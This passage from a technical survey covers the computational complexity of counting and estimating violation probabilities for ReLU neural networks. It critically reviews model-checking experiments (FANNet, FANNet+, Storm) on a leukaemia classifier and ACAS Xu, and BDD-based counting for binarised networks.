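The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network without ReLUs can be checked with one linear program. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, one can try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to $2^{300}$ patterns, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, though many of them can't occur. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, so simplifying the architecture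 doesn't help much.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the opposite question, whether *every* input is safe, is coNP-hard for equally small networks. For problems in coNP, "no" answers have short proofs. Here, a counterexample is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows of an equally short kind of proof that works for every safe network.

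### Counting the violations

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of the problems in NP. The best-known NP problem, SAT, is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Its counting version, #SAT, is to count the assignments that do this. Valiant proved in 1979 that #SAT is #P-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

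Marzari and colleagues gave the name #DNN-Verification to the problem of counting a network's violating inputs, and proved it #P-complete by translating formulas into networks. The following example uses a compact form of the translation from Sälzer and Lange, with one ReLU for each clause (each bracket) of the formula

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor c).$$

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The first clause fails only if $a$ and $b$ are both 0, which is when $1 - a - b$ is positive. In the second clause, "not $a$" becomes $1-a$, so the corresponding expression is $1 - (1-a) - c = a - c$. The network is

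$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b), \qquad v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-c), \qquad y = v_1 + v_2.$$

The output $y$ is the number of clauses that fail. Now call the output unsafe if $y = 0$.

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $y$ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | safe |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | safe |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unsafe |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unsafe |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | safe |
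| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unsafe |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | safe |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unsafe |

Four of the eight inputs are unsafe, and they are exactly the assignments that make the formula true. The same translation turns a formula with a thousand clauses into a network with a thousand ReLUs. A fast method for counting the unsafe inputs of such networks would therefore count satisfying assignments just as fast. Marzari and colleagues note that the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't automatically #P-complete. Counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete because the translation matches satisfying assignments with unsafe inputs one to one.

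The theorem assumes finite precision, meaning finitely many values for each input, since continuous inputs can't be counted. The proof itself uses only the values 0 and 1, and Marzari and colleagues remark that a finer grid would also do. It does, but not with the network above. The input $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ also gives $y = 0$, although it isn't an assignment of true and false, and if each variable can be 0, 0.5 or 1, then 10 of the 27 inputs are unsafe. Sälzer and Lange have a fix for this. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the expression

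$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

equals $\tfrac12$ only if $x$ is 0 or 1, and is smaller everywhere in between. If the property also requires this value of each variable, only the true/false inputs still count as unsafe.

Finite precision doesn't necessarily make verification easier. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) mentions that for quantised networks, which use low-precision numbers, verification is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a formula about strings of bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but may take enormous time, and it contains all of NP.

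### Counting can be hard when finding is easy

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Consider formulas in which every clause joins two variables by "or" and nothing is negated, such as $(a \lor b) \land (b \lor c)$. Setting every variable to true always satisfies such a formula. Yet Valiant showed that counting the solutions of these formulas is #P-hard, as *Approximating the Volume of Tropical Polytopes is Difficult* (2017) recounts. In the corresponding networks, the input $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ is always unsafe, but the violation probability is still hard to compute.

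Toda's theorem is further evidence that computing a probability is harder than finding one failure. As *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) describes it, a program that can call a #P solver can solve every problem in the "polynomial hierarchy" with a polynomial number of calls. This hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate between "there is" and "for all", such as whether there is a setting of a few weights for which all inputs are safe. A polynomial number of calls to an NP solver probably isn't enough to answer all such questions.

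The gap also appears in PCTL formulas. Suppose the inputs are the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ bits, all equally likely. The query $\mathsf{P}_{>0}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{unsafe}]$ is true if a violation exists, and deciding this is NP-complete. Replacing 0 with 0.5 makes the problem complete for PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether a majority of candidates pass a check. A program that could answer the query for every threshold could find the exact number of violations in about $n$ queries, by halving the range of possible counts each time.

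*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves the counting and majority results for networks with a single input and only three units in each hidden layer. These networks are deep, and their depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses. The input encodes a whole assignment in its base-4 digits, with a 1 for each true variable and a 3 for each false one, so "true, false" becomes $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{3}{16} = \tfrac{7}{16}$.

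The digits 1 and 3 leave gaps between the admissible numbers, in which the network's output can change gradually. Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at $\tfrac12$, and a ReLU network is continuous, so its output can't jump. A network with few inputs can therefore still be hard to analyse, because the number of possible inputs also depends on their precision. For these narrow networks, the counting result covers only the $2^n$ numbers that encode an assignment, and Bournez and colleagues leave open whether it extends to all real inputs. Their yes/no result does extend to all real inputs, but needs a fourth unit per layer.

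### Continuous inputs and volume

With continuous inputs, Sälzer and Lange's construction no longer shows that the probability is hard to compute. Its violating inputs are isolated points, which have no volume, so if the inputs are uniformly distributed, the violation probability is 0 whether or not the formula has a solution.

For continuous inputs, the argument rests on the difficulty of computing volumes. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, showed that computing the volume of a region bounded by flat faces is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus signs, and computing it is #P-hard. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, points out that the volume problem is hard even for the cube $[0,1]^n$ cut by one inequality $a_1x_1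 + \dots + a_nx_n \le b$. The volume of the remaining piece is the probability that a uniformly random point in the cube satisfies the inequality.

A "network" with one linear output and no ReLUs can express this. If all the weights $a_i$ are positive, checking whether a violating input exists takes a single test, at $x = (0, \dots, 0)$. The probability, by contrast, involves every corner $v$ of the cube:

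$$p = \frac{1}{n!\; a_1 \cdots a_n} \sum_{v \in \{0,1\}^n} (-1)^{|v|} \max(0,\; b - a_1v_1 - \dots - a_nv_n)^n,$$

where $|v|$ is the number of ones in $v$. Take $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 5x_3 \le 4$. Of the eight corners, only $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ contribute, and the result is $(4^3 - 2^3 - 1^3)/180 = 55/180$, or about 0.306. With 50 inputs the sum has $2^{50}$ terms, about $10^{15}$. Cleverer methods exist, but the theorem implies that none of them computes the exact value in polynomial time for every choice of weights, unless all #P problems are easy.

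Computing the volume remains hard even when each inequality has only two variables, as *Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata* (2020) proves for bounds on differences between variables. The clause network is of this type. With inputs from the whole cube, $y = 0$ means that $a + b \ge 1$ and $a \le c$. Writing $b'$ for $1-b$ turns this into $b' \le a \le c$, which is one of the six possible orders of three random numbers. The violation probability is therefore 1/6, whereas it was 1/2 for true/false inputs. In larger networks of this type, computing the volume can amount to counting the orders compatible with all the inequalities.

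It is also possible to build a network whose continuous violation probability equals the fraction of satisfying assignments. *Approximating the Volume of Tropical Polytopes is Difficult* does this for a related class of regions by cutting the range of every variable in half, and the idea carries over to ReLU networks. Let an input count as true if it is at least $\tfrac12$, and compute

$$z = \min\bigl(\max(a,b),\ \max(1-a,c)\bigr).$$

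ReLUs can do this because $\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, and the minimum has a similar formula. The output is unsafe if $z \ge \tfrac12$. Cutting the cube in half along each axis gives eight smaller cubes, one for each assignment. Apart from its boundary, each smaller cube is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Four are unsafe, so the probability is again 1/2. For a formula with $n$ variables, the violation probability of such a network is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$.

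ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and in a fixed number of dimensions the volume of a single polytope (a bounded region with flat faces) takes only polynomial time to compute, according to *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*. But the unsafe region usually consists of many polytopes. Each pattern $s$ of active and inactive ReLUs applies in one polytope $X_s$ of inputs. The network is linear there, so if linear inequalities define the forbidden outputs $U$, the unsafe part of $X_s$ is also a polytope. For uniform inputs from a region $X$,

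$$p = \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(X)} \sum_{s} \mathrm{vol}\bigl(\{x \in X_s : f(x) \in U\}\bigr).$$

A qualitative verifier only needs to find one pattern for which this set isn't empty. Computing $p$ from this formula requires finding every such pattern and calculating the volume of its set.

### What a search can skip

A verifier can skip any region that a rough bound proves safe, whether it is searching for one failure or computing the probability, because the region contains no counterexample and contributes 0 to the probability. The two tasks are also the same if the whole network is safe. They differ when a violation exists. The search ends once it finds one, but computing the probability also requires determining how far the unsafe area extends, and most of that work takes place along the area's boundary. If we divide a five-dimensional box into 100 slices along each axis, a flat boundary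 that cuts straight across the box can pass through $100^4$ cells, or 100 million, each partly safe and partly unsafe.

Marzari and colleagues ran a modern verifier on property $\phi_2$ for five ACAS Xu networks, and it took between 8 and 85 seconds per network. Their exact counter, which repeatedly splits the input region and calls a verifier on the parts, hadn't finished after 24 hours on any of the networks for which they list results. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because the two experiments used different verifiers. For example, the counter ran out of time on network 3-3, although the first verifier had returned UNSAT for it in 74 seconds, which means the count is 0.

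### State explosion

A probabilistic model checker solves one equation per state, so it takes time polynomial in the number of states. This efficiency is consistent with the results above because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem known as state explosion. In the PRISM listing for the sixteen-input network, adding one more input would take only a few extra lines but would multiply the number of input combinations by four.

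If all five gene readings in FANNet's leukaemia example vary independently from −11% to +11% in whole-percent steps, there are

$$23^5 = 6{,}436{,}343$$

combinations for a single patient. Widening the range to ±20% gives $41^5 = 115{,}856{,}201$. Storing one 8-byte number for each of these combinations takes a little under a gigabyte. With a sixth reading it would take 38 gigabytes, and with a seventh about 1.6 terabytes. A simple loop over the inputs avoids the memory problem but still needs one run per combination. The procedure in *FANNet* (2019) starts with a large noise range and reduces it until no noise vector changes the diagnosis, so it faces the largest state spaces first.

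Better engineering raises the limit. Naseer reports in the published version of *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis* that FANNet+ cuts the time for (qualitative) model checking by a factor of up to 8,000. With 41 values per input, though, that speedup allows only two more inputs in the same time. Checking every version of an image is infeasible. A 28 × 28 pixel image in which each pixel may stay the same or become one step lighter or darker has $3^{784}$ versions, or about $10^{374}$. Model checkers can also store large sets of states in compressed form, which sometimes works very well, but no compression method can work for every network unless #P problems can be solved efficiently.

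Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, consider a still more demanding task, AllDNN-Verification, which is to list all the safe regions. It is #P-hard because anyone with a complete list of non-overlapping regions can add up their sizes to get the safe share of the inputs, and hence the violation rate. The list can also be very long, or even infinite if its entries have to be boxes. For example, the unsafe region $b' \le a \le c$ has slanted faces, so finitely many boxes can't fill it exactly. Marzari and colleagues therefore settle for boxes with a minimum side length that together cover as much of the safe area as possible.

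### Exact values and two kinds of estimate

All these hardness results are about exact values. In practice an estimate is often good enough, and how hard it is to get one depends on how we measure its error. Suppose the true violation probability is one in a million:

| Task | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.000001 |
| Estimate with a relative error of 10% | roughly 0.0000009 to 0.0000011 |
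| Estimate with an additive error of 0.01 | 0 to 0.010001 |

For relative error, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Model Counting*, use the standard definition. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a small allowed failure probability $\delta$, the estimate $\hat p$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\left[\frac{p}{1+\varepsilon} \le \hat p \le (1+\varepsilon)\,p\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

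An acceptable estimate is 0 if and only if $p = 0$. Computing one therefore also settles the yes/no question, so it is NP-hard however large $\varepsilon$ is. This holds for continuous inputs too, because the network with the halved ranges has a violation probability of 0 exactly when its formula has no solution.

A relative-error estimate still seems easier to compute than the exact value. Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a randomized algorithm can compute one in polynomial time if it has access to an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers certain hard questions instantly. *The Relative Exponential Time Complexity of Approximate Counting Satisfying Assignments* (Traxler, 2012) reports that Stockmeyer's proof used an oracle stronger than NP, and that an oracle for NP problems was later found to be enough.

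The method imposes random conditions on the inputs, each met by about half of them, and queries the oracle on whether any violating input meets them all. If some violating input typically meets all the conditions when there are ten but none does when there are eleven, there are roughly $2^{10}$ violating inputs. With $n$ input bits there are about $n$ possible results, so a binary search needs only about $\log n$ queries. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that even a solver that returns a violating input with each "yes" can't manage with substantially fewer queries. For networks, a qualitative verifier could serve as the oracle if it can handle the random conditions, so faster yes/no verification should also make these estimates faster. No similar method is known for the exact count, and by Toda's theorem one would be very surprising.

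A relative-error estimate is easy to get in some cases. Gunluk gives a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for the cube cut by one inequality, even though computing the exact volume is #P-hard. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* lists a randomised algorithm for any single polytope. These methods rely on the region being convex, with no dents, holes or separate pieces. The unsafe region of a ReLU network can have all of these.

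Estimating the probability to within an additive error is much easier. Sampling does this by running the network on random inputs and reporting the fraction that fail. The number of samples needed depends on the desired error and confidence, but not on the number of possible inputs or the size of the network. Sampling therefore avoids state explosion, provided that drawing an input and running the network take little compute. But the estimate has a small chance of being off by more than the stated error, so it isn't a sound bound.

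An estimate with additive error also can't replace a search for a failure. If the allowed error is 0.01, an estimate of 0 is acceptable both for a network that never fails and for one that fails on one in a thousand inputs, a difference that matters a great deal for a collision-avoidance system. Reducing the error helps only if one knows how small a nonzero violation probability could be, and for $n$ equally likely input bits it can be as small as $2^{-n}$.

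## Experiments that run a model checker over every discretised input

A model checker can cover every discretised input of a small enough network despite state explosion. FANNet, the program for studying noise in a leukaemia classifier, is an attempt to do this for networks trained on real data. Its developers first used it for yes/no questions. They later connected it to the probabilistic model checker Storm and built a faster yes/no version, FANNet+.

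### Noise in a leukaemia classifier

The data come from 72 patients with acute lymphoblastic (ALL) or acute myeloid (AML) leukaemia and include 7,129 gene readings for each patient. In *FANNet*, an automatic selection method reduced these to five genes. The network has a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU units and two outputs, one for each type of leukaemia, and the larger output determines the diagnosis. After training on 38 patients, it diagnosed all of them correctly, along with 32 of the 34 test patients (94.12%).

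The experiment tests whether measurement noise could change these correct diagnoses. FANNet replaces each gene reading $x_i$ with

$$x_i' = x_i \left(1 + \frac{n_i}{100}\right),$$

where $n_i$ is a whole number between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Each of the five readings has its own $n_i$, so one may rise by 8% while another falls by 3%.

FANNet's model is a Kripke structure, so it specifies which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The model checker nuXmv searches for a path that violates the property $\mathsf{G}\,(\text{output} = \text{correct})$, which means that the output is always the correct diagnosis.

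For each correctly diagnosed patient, FANNet narrows the noise range until nuXmv proves that no noise vector in it changes the diagnosis.

The network's "noise tolerance", the largest noise range that changes none of the diagnoses, was ±11%. With five readings for each of 32 patients, this result covers about 206 million noisy records. It is exhaustive only for whole percentages, as *FANNet* acknowledges, so it doesn't cover noise of, for example, 10.5% on one gene and −3.2% on another.

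The figure of 11% also depends on the most fragile of the 32 patients. In Naseer and colleagues' detailed results, noise of up to ±20% can change only three patients' diagnoses, and noise of up to ±40% can change eight. A new patient could easily be more fragile than anyone in the test set. Even if the 32 are a random sample of the patients whom the network diagnoses correctly, up to 9% of such patients could have a tolerance below 11%, at 95% confidence. The two test patients with a wrong diagnosis don't count towards the tolerance.

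Naseer and colleagues also compared nuXmv with a MATLAB program that tries every noise vector. For noise ranges from ±1% to ±7%, nuXmv took much longer, but its running time and memory use grew more slowly as the range widened. They conclude that model checking has more of an advantage for larger networks, but the experiment doesn't test this, because it varied the noise range on a single network. The memory comparison also puts MATLAB at an avoidable disadvantage, because the program built a table of all noise vectors before it started (759,375 rows for ±7%), whereas a loop could generate them one at a time.

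### What the counterexamples suggest

nuXmv returns one counterexample at a time. To collect more, FANNet adds a condition to the property that excludes the noise vectors already found, and runs the model checker again. The collected vectors suggested two patterns. Noise turned AML into ALL much more often than the reverse, and the wrong diagnoses never involved a positive error on the fifth gene.

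*FANNet* attributes the difference between the diagnoses to the training data, in which about 70% of the patients have ALL. A second network, which predicts heart disease, fits this explanation because its training data were more balanced (55% to 45%) and its errors were less one-sided. But the two networks also differ in their data, size and number of layers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the imbalance.

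The second pattern was not quite right. With noise of up to ±40%, the faster FANNet+ found many more counterexamples, and a few of them had a positive error on the fifth gene. FANNet had found no such cases, but it had stopped at a time limit and so could not rule them out.

Collections of this kind are also a poor basis for estimating how often something happens, because the solver does not sample counterexamples at random. Even if 90 out of 100 collected vectors affect patients with AML, the share among all harmful vectors could be quite different.

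### How FANNet+ reduces the number of states

FANNet lists the possible noise vectors as separate states. FANNet+ represents the noise by a symbol and moves its limits into the property, which becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{output is correct}) \;\lor\; \mathsf{F}\,(\text{noise is outside the limits}).$$

Either the output is always correct, or the noise is larger than allowed, in which case a wrong output doesn't matter. Since the states no longer list the noise values, three merged states are enough for any number of noise vectors. Each output is one move away from the initial state, so the model checker also only has to examine paths of two states.

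After the reduction, the solver behind nuXmv still has to determine whether any permitted noise value leads to a wrong output, which is the same problem an ordinary network verifier solves. With its three states, FANNet+ is in effect such a verifier with a temporal-logic interface.

It is much faster than FANNet, though, by a factor of up to 8,000. When Naseer and colleagues tested the leukaemia network, the average check at the widest noise range in the comparison went from about 2.4 hours to less than a second. The heart-disease network has three hidden layers and 622 weights and biases. It takes 13 inputs, but the noise affects only the four that are continuous measurements. Naseer gives these figures for FANNet:

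| Noise range | States | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 163 | about 7 minutes |
| ±2% | 1,251 | about 3.8 hours |
| ±10% | 388,963 | more than 24 hours |

FANNet+ needed three states and at most about 15 seconds in each case.

These speed-ups are relative to a very slow baseline. The ±10% range contains only 194,481 noise vectors. Running a network with 622 parameters on all of them takes around 120 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. A simple loop would have been faster than both versions. The symbolic method becomes more attractive with finer steps. In steps of 0.1%, the same range contains 1.6 billion noise vectors, and the loop would take more than 8,000 times as long, while the model in FANNet+ would still have three states.

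The heart-disease network has a noise tolerance below 1%. It diagnosed 36 of 42 test patients correctly, but noise of up to ±2% could change the result for five of them, and noise of up to ±10% could change it for 13.

### ACAS Xu, one input at a time

A noise check starts from a known patient, but a safety property of ACAS Xu covers a whole region of flight situations. Naseer found that FANNet couldn't check these properties even with 24 hours for each. Putting the whole region into the property, as FANNet+ does with noise, can also make the formula too large for the solver. FANNet+ therefore has two ways of reducing the region. One is the evenly spaced grid that missed every violation of $\phi_2$. It also found no violations of the other three properties in the study.

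The other is random input segmentation, which works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each input into a few equal segments.
2. Choose one input to vary over its full range.
3. For each of the other four inputs, choose a segment and pick a random value from it.
4. Run the model checker with these four values fixed and the chosen input free.
5. If it finds a violation, stop. Otherwise, go on to the next combination of segments, and when there are none left, let a different input vary.

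For $\phi_2$, the distance has three segments, each angle has four and each speed has two. If the distance varies, there are $4 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 64$ combinations for the other inputs. Adding up the combinations for all five choices gives

$$64 + 48 + 48 + 96 + 96 = 352$$

separate checks. Each check covers a straight line through the five-dimensional region, including every point between the grid values, so it can find violations that a coarse grid would miss. The checks are independent of one another and could run in parallel.

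This method can never certify that a network is safe, because the 352 lines it searches have no volume and almost every input in the region lies outside them. FANNet+ therefore reports a violation, a timeout, or an end without a result, but never UNSAT. Its violations should all be real, because it checks a model of the network itself rather than an approximation that might add outputs the network can't produce. It doesn't give a violation probability either, because the search stops at the first bad input and doesn't measure how much of each line is unsafe.

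Naseer compared the results with those of two conventional verifiers, Reluplex and its successor Marabou. With a two-hour time limit, FANNet+ found a violation in every case where the other two had found one, unless it ran out of time. In one case, network 2_2 with property $\phi_4$, FANNet+ reported a violation but both verifiers returned UNSAT.

Under property $\phi_4$, the network should not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying in the same direction, but more slowly. If the network gives that advice for even one input in the region, the UNSAT verdicts are wrong. Naseer states that she and her colleagues confirmed the counterexample with Maraboupy, the Python interface to Marabou, and concludes that FANNet+ is correct.

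However, her account of the disagreement doesn't list the input or explain how two verifiers missed it. They may have made a rounding error, or FANNet+ may have used slightly different limits for the region, scaled the inputs differently, or treated a tie between two scores differently. To decide between these explanations, one only has to check that the five input values lie in the region and run the network once. Until someone outside the group does this, the case is better evidence that counterexamples should be published in full than that one tool is superior.

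### Replacing nuXmv with Storm

The yes/no experiments show that ±20% noise can change three of the 32 leukaemia diagnoses, but not how likely it is to do so. To compute this probability, Naseer replaced nuXmv with Storm. The classifier again has one hidden layer and the same accuracy, and the noise still takes whole-percent values.

The probability of a correct diagnosis was 1.0 for noise of up to ±11%, in agreement with nuXmv, and fell slowly beyond that. The graph extends to ±20% and is marked with a probability of 0.98 and a remark that the network is robust even to large noise.

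This makes it possible to estimate roughly how fragile the three vulnerable patients are. Suppose that 0.98 is the value at ±20%, that it is an average over the same 32 patients, and that all noise vectors are equally likely. The other 29 patients contribute no errors, so the three must account for the whole 2%. On average, the network would then misdiagnose each of them with probability

$$\frac{0.02 \times 32}{3} \approx 0.21.$$

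The estimate illustrates what a probability can add to a yes/no check, which would give the same answer if only one of the 116 million noise vectors changed the diagnosis. But it depends on assumptions that Naseer doesn't confirm, above all the weights of the noise vectors.

In Storm's results, the probability of a correct result within the ±20% range fell for patients with AML but stayed at 1.0 for those with ALL. This doesn't show what causes the difference between the diagnoses, but it is better evidence of a difference than the collected counterexamples, because the calculation includes every noise vector and not just those the solver returned.

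The results for single genes are harder to interpret. When the noise affected one gene at a time, the network was most sensitive to positive errors on the third gene and to negative errors on the fifth. The fifth gene was also the least sensitive to positive errors, which fits the earlier findings. But the graphs only run from 0.4 to 0.6. If no combination of errors up to ±11% on all five genes can change a diagnosis, then an error of that size on one gene can't either, so the probability should be 1.0. The values may also include the chance of the error being positive or negative, which would make 0.5 a perfect score. Naseer doesn't explain the scale, so the order of the genes is more informative than the values.

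Storm's calculation, like nuXmv's, is exhaustive only over whole-percent noise around each chosen patient. It doesn't cover the gene readings that other patients might have. The resulting probability is therefore not the chance that the network will misdiagnose the next patient. Calculating that chance would require a distribution over patients as well as over noise, and it would have to include the two patients whom the network misdiagnoses without any noise.

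The study also doesn't show how far the method could scale. All its probabilities come from one network with five gene inputs and 20 hidden units. At ±20%, there are already almost 116 million noise vectors for each patient, but Naseer doesn't report Storm's running time or memory use.

### Does the noise grow with the reading?

So far, the noise has always been a percentage of the reading, which Naseer calls relative noise. Most research on network robustness instead adds noise after normalisation, the step that rescales all inputs to a common range, here from 0 to 1. It then limits the size of the noise vector $\Delta x$ by a norm:

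$$\|\Delta x\|_p = \Bigl(\sum_i |\Delta x_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}, \qquad \|\Delta x\|_\infty = \max_i |\Delta x_i|.$$

The $L_1$ norm adds up the changes to all inputs, the $L_2$ norm is the ordinary distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input.

Naseer repeated the Storm experiment with all three norms, in steps of 0.01. This time the network had no measurable noise tolerance, since even the smallest step could change a diagnosis. The results no longer showed a difference between ALL and AML or, with the $L_\infty$ norm, between genes. She argues that relative noise is more realistic and reveals more about the network.

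Her example doesn't quite support this. She points out that a normalised change of 0.01 could mean a change of 100 for a reading of 10,000 but only 1 for a reading of 100. Both changes are 1% of the reading, so the relative noise is the same, and the network tolerates relative noise of up to 11%.

Suppose readings for one gene range from 0 to 10,000, so a normalised change of 0.01 always means 100 units. That is 1% for a patient with a reading of 10,000 and 50% for a patient with a reading of 200. Relative noise of 11% changes the second patient's reading by only 22 units, or 0.0022 after normalisation. The network could pass the relative test at 11% and fail the norm-based test at 0.01 because the relative test never changes small readings by much.

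In the norm-based experiment, the curves for the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms also coincide, which needs an explanation. In five dimensions, the $L_\infty$ limit allows a cube of noise vectors with about six times the volume of the ball that the $L_2$ limit allows. Two such different sets could produce the same probabilities by coincidence, but this would be unexpected over the whole range. The match could also be a sign of a mistake in the model.

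Which kind of noise is more realistic depends on the measuring device. A scale miscalibrated by 2% makes relative errors, while a constant background signal adds the same amount to every reading, and many instruments do both. Naseer argues that relative noise is more plausible, but gives no measurements of the errors in the gene readings. If small readings have a constant background error, the tolerance of 11% is too optimistic.

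## Exact counting and guaranteed intervals without a Markov chain

A violation probability can be computed without a Markov chain. Some programs count the violating inputs in a finite set exactly, without running the network on every one. Others accept continuous inputs and return an interval guaranteed to contain the probability.

### Counting with a yes/no verifier

An ordinary network verifier can do the counting if a program calls it on smaller and smaller boxes of inputs. The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues treats each box as follows:

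1. Check whether the box contains an unsafe input. If it doesn't, the box adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, check whether the box contains a safe input, by running the verifier with the postcondition negated. If it doesn't, every input in the box is unsafe, and the algorithm adds the size of the box to the count.
3. If the box contains both kinds of input, cut it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

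The network with sixteen inputs is unsafe exactly when $x_1 = 3$. The full set contains safe and unsafe inputs, so the algorithm cuts it into $x_1 \in \{0,1\}$ and $x_1 \in \{2,3\}$. The first half is safe. The second is mixed, and another cut along $x_1$ separates the safe inputs with $x_1 = 2$ from the four unsafe ones with $x_1 = 3$. The whole count takes eight calls to the verifier. If the second cut is along $x_2$ instead, both quarters are still mixed, and the total rises to 15 calls, almost one per input.

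The counter can use any complete verifier, so it benefits whenever verifiers improve. Marzari and colleagues warn that an incomplete verifier, which sometimes can't decide, may make the count too high.

They also remark that the method doesn't need a grid if the verifier can handle continuous values. That is true only if finitely many of these boxes can fill the unsafe region exactly. If a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 is unsafe when $x > 0.72$, repeated halving never produces an edge at 0.72, so one box always stays mixed and the recursion never ends. The recursion always ends on a grid, because a box with a single point can't be mixed, so "exact" refers to the result on the grid.

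Marzari and colleagues tested the counter on small random networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. For three networks with two inputs, it computed violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%, taking 196 to 234 minutes each. With five or ten inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

These times are long even for two inputs. A grid with three decimal places has about a million points, and a simple loop could evaluate a network with some 1,100 weights at all of them in seconds. The recursion should have an advantage only on much finer grids. A grid with a million steps along each axis has $10^{12}$ points, but a straight boundary passes through only a few million of the smallest boxes.

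### Decision diagrams for binarised networks

In a binarised neural network, the weights and the values that pass between blocks of layers are all +1 or −1. Such networks need little memory and power, so they suit small devices. Their inputs are also +1 or −1, so the set of possible inputs is finite.

*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the output of a unit in such a network depends only on how many of its inputs match the signs of their weights. Suppose a unit computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$, where each input is +1 or -1, and outputs +1 if the result is at least 0. If $t$ of the three conditions $x_1 = +1$, $x_2 = +1$ and $x_3 = -1$ hold, the sum is $t - (3-t) = 2t - 3$, so the unit outputs +1 exactly when at least two of the conditions hold. In general, each unit corresponds to a "cardinality constraint".

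$$\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n \ge k,$$

where $\ell_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th condition holds and 0 otherwise. Bias terms and the normalisation inside the block change the number $k$ and can reverse a condition, but the constraint keeps this form.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) can store such a constraint compactly. It is a graph in which each node stands for one input variable and has two outgoing edges, one for each value. Every path ends in "true" or "false", and identical parts of the graph are stored only once. For a cardinality constraint, paths that have read the same inputs can share a node if the same number of conditions have held so far. A constraint that requires at least 50 of 100 conditions therefore needs only about 2,500 nodes, although there are $2^{100}$ possible inputs.

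The full method builds a diagram for each unit, combines the diagrams within a block, and then connects the blocks. The network's final decision is also a set of cardinality constraints, because the network chooses a class when that class's score exceeds each of the others. The method produces one diagram per class, containing exactly the inputs in the chosen region that the network assigns to that class.

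Counting then works backwards from the ends of the paths. In the example with three conditions, if the first holds, the unit outputs +1 when at least one of the other two holds, which is true for 3/4 of their combinations. If the first fails, both others must hold, which is true for 1/4. The average is 1/2, so four of the eight inputs make the unit output +1.

A probabilistic model checker performs the same calculation on a Markov chain that draws one input at a time, with probability 1/2 for each value. A decision diagram is in effect a Markov chain with many states merged, because each unit depends only on a count.

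Zhang and colleagues' program, BNNQuanalyst, handled networks with up to 784 inputs, 200 hidden units and four internal blocks (12 layers). The networks classified small images of handwritten digits or clothing. An earlier method based on decision diagrams was limited to about 64 inputs and five hidden units. BNNQuanalyst was hundreds of times faster on average than a program that estimates the count from a logical formula. It counts the misclassified images near a given image, both in total and for each wrong class.

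The diagrams for single units are always small, but combining them can produce an enormous diagram. This is unavoidable for some networks because counting is #P-complete. To keep the diagrams smaller, the program works out which values can reach each block from the chosen region and ignores the rest.

An exact count is a stronger result here than on a grid of continuous inputs, because it applies to the real system if the device runs the binarised network on binary inputs. It doesn't apply to an ordinary network that someone later converts to binary form, because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, the conversion generally doesn't preserve the violating inputs.

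### Counting for fixed-point networks

Many small devices use quantised networks with a precision between these extremes. Downing, Eiers and colleagues count misclassified inputs for such networks in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*. Their networks store each number in eight bits, four of them after the binary point, so all values are multiples of 1/16 and an input between −1 and 1 has 33 possible values.

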